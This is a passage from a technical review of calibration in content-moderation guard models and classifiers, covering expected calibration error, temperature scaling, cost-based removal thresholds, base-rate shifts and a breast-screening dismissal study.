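| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7% → 21.7% | 19.7% → 15.2% |
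| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0% → 21.8% | 15.5% → 15.7% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% → 24.1% | 18.1% → 33.7% |

On the five mixed sets, contextual calibration helped only two of the six models. The models' calibration errors before correction are also more similar on these sets, and WildGuard is no longer the best calibrated. WildGuard's results show why the harmful-only sets are misleading. Contextual calibration lowered its ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on one of them, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on a set where 31% of the prompts are harmful.

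### General-purpose models as moderators

Hu's benchmark, Safety-Flag, combines about 1,400 items from seven existing safety benchmarks. Roughly half of the items are harmful. The table shows the results for six general-purpose models. A false alarm is a harmless item that the model flags, and a miss is a harmful item that it doesn't flag.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | Fitted T | ECE after scaling |
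|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 5.9 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 2.7 | 0.048 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 6.2 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 8.1 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 5.7 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 9.0 | 0.118 |

All six models were overconfident, and most needed far higher temperatures than the image networks in earlier experiments. Hu leaves Qwen2.5-32B out of the main ranking because it ran partly at reduced numerical precision. Among the other five, ECE ranged from 0.127 to 0.368. OLMo had the lowest ECE but missed more harmful items than any of the others. Qwen2.5-32B had almost the same ECE as OLMo but missed far fewer, so a low ECE is not enough to tell which kind of mistake a model makes.

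Temperature scaling cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It worked least well in absolute terms for Llama, which flagged 89% of the items although only half were harmful. Platt scaling might do better, because its intercept can correct a general tendency to flag items.

The models also output a confidence score from 1 to 10. These scores had a lower ECE than the token probabilities for every model, but were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

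### Calibration error sorted by true label

Hu also reports ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama's ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, and Hu describes the model as "near-perfectly calibrated on harmful items".

A hypothetical model shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose it flags exactly the items that Llama flags but reports calibrated probabilities, so its overall ECE is zero. About 52% of the flagged items are harmful, so it gives each of them a 0.52 probability of being harmful. About 34% of the unflagged items are harmful, so it gives each of those 0.34, or a confidence of 0.66 that the item is harmless.

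This model classifies 92% of the harmful items correctly, with a confidence of 0.52, and 8% incorrectly, with a confidence of 0.66. Its ECE on harmful items is therefore 0.92 × 0.48 + 0.08 × 0.66, or about 0.49. The table gives the same calculation for OLMo.

| Model | ECE, all items | ECE, harmful items | ECE, harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, measured | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 |
| Same decisions, perfectly calibrated | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
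| OLMo-2-7B, measured | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 |
| Same decisions, perfectly calibrated | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Llama's ECE on harmful items is only 0.03 because it flags nearly everything with high confidence, which is correct whenever the item is harmful. If Llama were perfectly calibrated overall, its ECE on harmful items would rise to 0.49.

The gaps arise because a probability of 0.52 describes a mixture of harmful and harmless items, and sorting by the true label splits that mixture. This happens even when there are equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. The gaps disappear only in special cases, such as when flagged and unflagged items are equally common at every level of confidence. The false-alarm and miss rates show more directly which mistakes a model makes, and a reliability diagram for the harmful class shows whether the model's warnings are overconfident.

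Hu also tested four dedicated guard models on six of the seven benchmarks. Their average ECE ranged from 0.076 to 0.178, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. However, each benchmark has only about 200 items, so chance alone could give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.05. Some of the guard models' training data also overlapped with the benchmarks.

### A guard model that compares two explanations of the text

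Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, present LLaDA-Guard, which doesn't predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". It builds on a masked diffusion model, a kind of language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of a message and measures how well it can restore them when told that the message is unsafe, and again when told that it is safe. The difference in log-probability serves as the logit:

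z = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe)

If the text is four times as probable under "unsafe" as under "safe", the predicted probability of harm is 0.8. This calculation assumes that safe and unsafe messages are equally common.

The training loss is cross-entropy on this probability plus a generative term, which rewards the model for restoring the text when given the correct label. With unlimited data and exact probabilities, both terms would lead to the true class probability for a population that is half unsafe. If the generative term improves calibration, it must therefore do so through its effect on training with limited data.

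LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 0.0875 across seven datasets, the lowest of thirteen guard models. Llama Guard 3 was next with 0.0951, followed by WildGuard with 0.1091. LLaDA-Guard also had the lowest average Brier score and cross-entropy, but it had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets.

Another dataset contains only harmless prompts, so ECE on it doesn't measure calibration. Without that dataset, LLaDA-Guard still has the lowest average ECE, 0.077, compared with 0.088 for WildGuard.

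Lek and colleagues separately measure the share of all items that a model misclassifies with a confidence above 0.9. A low ECE doesn't rule out these confident errors, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 5% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.95. LLaDA-Guard had low values on both measures. Qwen3Guard ranked harmful items best but had more confident errors and a higher ECE. The share of confident errors is also an incomplete measure, since it would be zero for any model that never reports a confidence above 0.9.

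These results don't show that the generative term improved calibration, because LLaDA-Guard also differs from the other classifiers in its underlying model, training data and scoring method. It averages its score over three random choices of hidden words, and Lek and colleagues found that averaging over several choices gave a lower ECE than using one.

The paper also tests a version that predicts the label directly and finds it less accurate. Both versions use the same trained weights, so the comparison measures the effect of how the model produces its answer, not the effect of the training loss. The paper reports no ECE for the direct version.

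Comparing ECE values across studies is also risky. For Llama Guard 3, Lek and colleagues report 7.1% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 7.7% on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts. Liu and colleagues report 13.9% and 14.5% for the same model on the same benchmarks. Some studies measure agreement with something other than a safety label. *ProbGuard* (2026), for example, compares its predicted risks with targets derived from the output distributions of language models.

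### What a controlled comparison would need

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself removes some of the differences. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training guard models to be more robust to changes in wording also improved their calibration. Hu tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that others had trained further to reason before answering, and its ECE was 0.109, compared with 0.368 for the earlier version. In both cases, however, the loss was not the only thing that changed.

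To isolate the effect of the loss, researchers would have to fine-tune separate copies of one pretrained language model with cross-entropy, focal loss, label smoothing and class weighting. They would need to train every copy on the same labelled messages for the same number of steps, with several runs for each loss. They would read the probability from the same two tokens each time and test on messages that include both classes in realistic proportions.

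They would then compare the copies before and after post-hoc calibration, fitting temperature scaling and Platt scaling to each copy on the same held-out messages. They would need a proper score and the risk-coverage curve as well as ECE, to check whether a better calibrated copy had lost information about which messages are harmful.

The most direct test for LLaDA-Guard would be to retrain it on the same 40,000 examples without the generative term, keep the same scoring method, and compare the calibration of the two versions.

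## When miscalibration changes a safety decision

A platform that removes harmful messages decides whether to remove each one by comparing its predicted probability of being harmful with a threshold. A distorted probability does damage if it changes that decision, and whether it does depends largely on how the platform chose the threshold.

### A threshold based on the costs of mistakes

Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm (removing a harmless message) and C_FN the cost of a miss (leaving a harmful one), and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. If a message has a probability p of being harmful, removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP and leaving it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Removing it is cheaper when

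p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if both mistakes are equally bad.

The formula can also convert a threshold into the relative harm it implies for false positives and false negatives. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues explain that a doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 0.1 accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

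*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that such a rule forces a choice on every case, however uncertain. A platform can add human review as a third option. Suppose a review costs 0.4 times as much as a false alarm and the reviewer is always right. The platform should leave messages with a probability p below 0.021 (where 19p is less than 0.4), remove those above 0.6 (where 1 − p is less than 0.4) and send the rest to the reviewer.

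Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, study a general version of this rule, in which a system defers to a person when the expected loss of its own prediction is too high. When they estimated the loss of a weak CIFAR-10 classifier from a stronger network's class probabilities, the average error was 0.28, compared with 1.09 for the best network trained to predict the loss directly. They argue that better calibration improves such estimates, but temperature scaling the stronger network's probabilities raised the error to 1.71.

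### The same threshold with different losses

Suppose a message has a true probability of 0.01 of being harmful, and a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. The expected harm, measured in false alarms, is 0.19 if the platform leaves the message up and 0.99 if it removes it, so the platform should leave it up. For ideally trained two-class networks, the third column of the table gives the true probability above which a threshold of 0.05 leads to removal.

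| Training method | Prediction for η = 0.01 | Removes messages with η above | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.059 | 0 | 0.095 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.154 | 0.0003 | 0.25 |
| Class weighting, w = 99 | 0.500 | 0.0005 | 0.84 |

With any of the three modified losses, the platform would remove the message, increasing the expected harm by the equivalent of 0.80 false alarms. With label smoothing, it would remove every message with any chance of being harmful, because the network never predicts a probability below 0.05.

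Each network's corrected threshold is the prediction it gives when the true probability is 0.05. For label smoothing, this is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.095. For class weighting, the odds of 1 to 19 become 99 to 19, or a probability of 0.84. With these thresholds, all four networks lead to the same decisions.

A review option limits the damage from distorted predictions. If review has a decision loss of 0.4, all three distorted predictions fall in the review range, so the platform incurs a loss of 0.4 instead of 0.99 for a message it should have left alone.

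The opposite failure occurs when false alarms are worse than misses. Suppose the platform automatically suspends accounts, and a wrongful suspension is 19 times as bad as a miss. The threshold is then 0.95. Label smoothing at α = 0.1 caps predictions at 0.95, so the platform would never suspend anyone. Focal loss with γ = 2 turns a true probability of 0.99 into about 0.85, and its prediction passes 0.95 only when the true probability is above 0.9997. Correcting for these distortions lowers the threshold to 0.905 for label smoothing and 0.75 for focal loss. Class weighting again makes the platform suspend too many accounts, starting at a true probability of only 0.16.

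Rules that use entropy instead of confidence have the same problem. Gharoun and colleagues discuss a rule that accepts a two-class prediction only if its entropy is below 0.1 bits, which requires a confidence of about 0.987. (They give 0.93, but that corresponds to 0.37 bits.) A network trained with label smoothing at α = 0.1 can't reach this confidence, so a person would have to review every case.

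### When the distortion does no harm

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, calculate exactly how much miscalibration costs. Take all the cases with the same prediction, and let c be the share of them that are positive. If the prediction and c lead to the same decision, miscalibration costs nothing. If they lead to different decisions, the expected extra cost per case is

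(C_FP + C_FN) × |c − t|,

where t is the cost-based threshold. For the message above, this is 20 × |0.01 − 0.05| = 0.80, the same as before. An error that carries a prediction across the threshold is therefore cheap if the true frequency is close to the threshold. A much larger error costs nothing if it stays on one side.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove that moving the threshold works as well as recalibrating the probabilities if the frequency of positive cases never falls as the predicted probability rises. Two-class focal loss, label smoothing and class weighting all meet this condition in the ideal case. A platform can correct for the distortion without knowing the training loss by trying different thresholds on representative labelled messages and keeping the one with the lowest total cost.

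*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that a model used with a single fixed threshold needs to be calibrated only at that threshold. For all other cases, it is enough to know whether they lie above or below it. But if the class balance or the harm from each type of error changes, the developer needs calibrated probabilities at other values to set the new threshold.

A team with a fixed review budget doesn't need calibrated scores either. If it always reviews the 500 messages with the highest scores each day, only the ranking matters. But if label smoothing has damaged the ranking, changing the threshold won't repair it.

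Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee the best decisions. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.04 to a large group of messages, where the true probability is 0.2 for one fifth of them and zero for the rest. The prediction is calibrated because the average true probability is 0.04. Since this is below the 0.05 threshold, the platform removes none of the messages, at an expected cost of 0.76 per message. If the network could tell the two kinds apart, the platform would remove only the first kind, and the expected cost would average 0.16 per message. Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive bounds on this difference. In experiments on text classification, the bounds identified cases where further fine-tuning would improve decisions more than recalibration alone.

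### When the distortion does harm

The clearest danger is a threshold calculated from costs, because the calculation assumes that the predictions are true probabilities. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured this with net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients.

Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. For the ovarian tumours described earlier, the models trained on rebalanced data had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 0.3 or higher. Doctors who used these models to select patients at those thresholds would have done worse than by treating nobody.

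Expected counts also depend on the numerical values of the probabilities. If 100,000 messages each have a true probability of 0.01 of being harmful, about 1,000 of them are harmful. The class-weighted predictions add up to 50,000 and the label-smoothing predictions to 5,900. A platform that planned its review staff from the class-weighted total would hire about fifty times as many people as it needed.

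Distortion can change the ranking of messages when a platform combines scores from different networks. Suppose one network, trained with a class weight of 99, detects harassment, and another, trained with cross-entropy, detects threats. If the platform sorts messages by the higher of the two scores, a message with a 0.01 probability of being harassment gets a score of 0.5 and ranks above one with a 0.4 probability of being a threat, even though each network ranks messages correctly within its own category.

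Miscalibrated probabilities can also mislead the people who read them. A doctor who sees a 50% risk of cancer may recommend surgery that they would not consider at 1%. Tuning a decision threshold inside the software doesn't help someone who decides from the displayed probability.

### When the base rate changes

Suppose a platform trained its network on data in which 1% of messages were harmful, then opens a new service where only 0.1% are. If each class of message looks the same on both services, the odds for every message change by the same factor:

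(0.001 / 0.999) / (0.01 / 0.99) = 0.099

A message that had a probability of 0.2 on the old service has odds of 0.25 × 0.099 = 0.025 on the new one, or a probability of 0.024. This is below the threshold of 0.05, so the platform should leave the message up. A probability of 0.8 falls to 0.28, which still justifies removal. The platform could raise the threshold from 0.05 to 0.35 instead of correcting every prediction.

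Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, separates the evidence in each case from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more common the input's features are among positive cases than among negative ones. To find it, one divides the predicted odds by the odds of the positive class in the training data. For the message with a probability of 0.2, it is 0.25 × 99, or about 25. The platform should remove a message when

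likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (share of harmless messages / share of harmful ones).

The right-hand side is 99/19, or 5.2, on the old service and 999/19, or 52.6, on the new one. The output odds of a network trained with a class weight of 99 equal the likelihood ratio here, so its probability threshold rises from 0.84 to 0.98.

This correction fails if the kinds of messages within each class change. For example, the base rate may be lower on the new service because another filter has already removed the obvious insults. The remaining harmful messages are then subtler than those in the training data, and the old likelihood ratios are wrong for them.

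The platform also needs to know the new base rate. Black-box shift estimation, which needs no new labels, estimates it from the share of cases the classifier flags. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of harmful messages and 2% of harmless ones. If it flags 2.088% of messages on the new service, the base rate is (0.02088 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 0.001. The estimate is sensitive to small measurement errors when harm is rare. If the developer had measured the false-alarm rate as 2.1% instead of 2%, the estimated base rate would be negative.

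Alsulaimawi's method instead updates its estimate after every message. In one test on mammography data, the ratio of positive to negative cases was a quarter of that in training. The method reached an F1 score of 0.68, compared with 0.61 for black-box shift estimation and 0.45 for a network trained with class weights. All the tests used small networks on tabular data, and Alsulaimawi created the shifts by resampling the test cases, so the assumption that the classes themselves don't change held exactly. When he added noise to the features in a similar test, the F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.61, and with more noise it fell below 0.35.

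The method also did worse than black-box shift estimation once the network's expected calibration error (ECE) exceeded about 0.20. Alsulaimawi recommends an ECE below 0.05 before deployment, but meeting that threshold isn't enough for rare hazards. The moderation example in the section on measurement had an ECE of 0.008, yet its warnings at 0.8 were right 40% of the time.

Another problem is that the method uses the share of recent cases with a likelihood ratio above 1 as one of its two signals for estimating the base rate. This share can be far from the base rate even if every ratio is exact. For example, if the base rate is 0.1%, and 10% of harmless messages and 90% of harmful ones have a ratio above 1, the share is about 10%. The signal has a weight of 0.4 in the experiments, so it alone would push the estimate to about 4%, which is 40 times the true rate.

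A random sample of labelled messages avoids these problems but has to be large. At a base rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten harmful messages, so the standard error is about a third of the estimate.

### Dismissing breast-screening cases

In breast screening, a network could reduce radiologists' workload by dismissing the cases least likely to show cancer. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the training loss affects how many cases a network can dismiss while missing very few cancers.

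The study compared five losses on the same pretrained image network. It kept that network fixed and trained only a small final classifier, so the loss was the main difference. Each training batch had 20 cancer images and 60 others, a far higher share of cancers than in the screening data, so the study treated the outputs as scores rather than probabilities of cancer.

The loss they propose adds cross-entropy, focal loss with γ = 2 and a small penalty on cancer images that score too close to the dismissal threshold:

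penalty = max(0, τ + 0.1 − q),

where τ is the threshold and q is the score. If τ is 0.05, a cancer image with a score of 0.08 gets a penalty of 0.07, and one above 0.15 gets none. Before each epoch, the method recalculates τ on held-out images as the highest threshold at which the share of cancer images among those dismissed is still below 1%, with 95% confidence.

After training, Shafie and colleagues used a labelled fifth of the cases to choose thresholds that would keep at least 98% or 95% of the cancers, then applied them to the other cases. The table shows the share of cases dismissed in NLBS, a Canadian screening dataset, and RSNA, a larger one from the United States and Australia.

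| Loss | NLBS, 98% target | NLBS, 95% target | RSNA, 98% target | RSNA, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Missed target | Missed target | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| Cross-entropy + Brier score | 12.1% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 13.4% |
| Cross-entropy + focal loss | 10.9% | 16.4% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Both, with penalty at fixed τ = 0.05 | 15.5% | 18.6% | 9.9% | 17.1% |
| Both, with penalty at updated τ | 19.7% | 21.7% | 14.3% | 19.7% |

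("Both" means cross-entropy and focal loss.) The proposed loss dismissed the most cases in every column, even on RSNA, where its AUC was the lowest of the five, at 0.714 compared with 0.722 to 0.728 for the others. A loss can evidently improve the ranking among the lowest scores, where dismissal happens, while making the overall ranking slightly worse.

These differences don't measure calibration, because the dismissal rates depend only on the order of the scores. Adding the Brier score or focal loss to cross-entropy helped in some columns and made little difference in others.

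The NLBS results depend on very few cancers. The threshold-setting group had only 30, so keeping 98% of them meant missing none, and the lowest-scoring cancer alone determined the threshold. The reported confidence bounds imply that the proposed loss missed one of the 119 cancers in the other group at the 98% target. Cross-entropy failed the target, so it must have missed at least three, possibly only two more than the proposed loss. The agreement with RSNA, which has 486 cancers, makes the result more convincing, but Shafie and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with different random splits.

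They also trained models on RSNA and tested them on NLBS. At the 95% target, the model trained with the proposed loss dismissed 19.9% of cases, compared with 13.5% for the model trained with cross-entropy. But they chose new thresholds using labelled NLBS cases, so the test doesn't show whether a threshold chosen in one screening programme would be safe in another.

### From choosing a loss to monitoring decisions

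A developer who needs probabilities should normally train with cross-entropy and account for how serious each kind of error is afterwards. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with accounting for it during training. They trained networks on chest X-rays and on CIFAR images, either weighting one class 99 times as heavily as the others or using no class weights. They then adjusted the unweighted network's predictions with the class-weighting formula and judged both networks by the weighted loss.

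The network trained without weights had a lower average weighted loss in all seven comparisons, even though the other network was trained on that loss. For pneumonia, the weighted loss averaged over five runs was 0.749 without weights in training and 0.805 with them. Its final classifications, scored with the same weights, were better in five comparisons, usually by a small margin, and equal in two.

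Autor and colleagues attribute this to weaker incentives to learn. With a weight of 99, the ideal prediction rises only from 0.990 to 0.997 as the true probability goes from 0.5 to 0.8, so telling these cases apart barely reduces the loss. They add that weighting strengthens the incentive at extreme probabilities, so it could still help on some tasks. A modified loss is worth using if it improves the ranking where decisions happen, as the *TRUST* penalty seems to, but the developer should compare it with cross-entropy on held-out data.

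The next step is to undo the distortion, either with the exact inverse for the loss or with a correction fitted on representative held-out messages. If the platform will only use one threshold, tuning that threshold on the same messages works equally well.

The developer should then check the predictions near the threshold, where errors change decisions. Of 1,000 messages with corrected predictions close to 0.05, about 50 should be harmful, give or take 7. If 80 are harmful, the network underestimates the risk there, and the platform is leaving up messages it should remove.

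After deployment, the platform has to keep collecting labels, including for messages that it left up. Moderators mostly see messages that the network flagged or users reported, so without a random sample of the rest, the platform can't tell how many harmful messages it misses. If calibration gets worse, the pattern of errors helps identify the cause. When only the base rate has changed, multiplying all the odds by one factor restores calibration at every score. If different scores need different factors, the messages themselves have probably changed, and the developer has to recalibrate or retrain the network.
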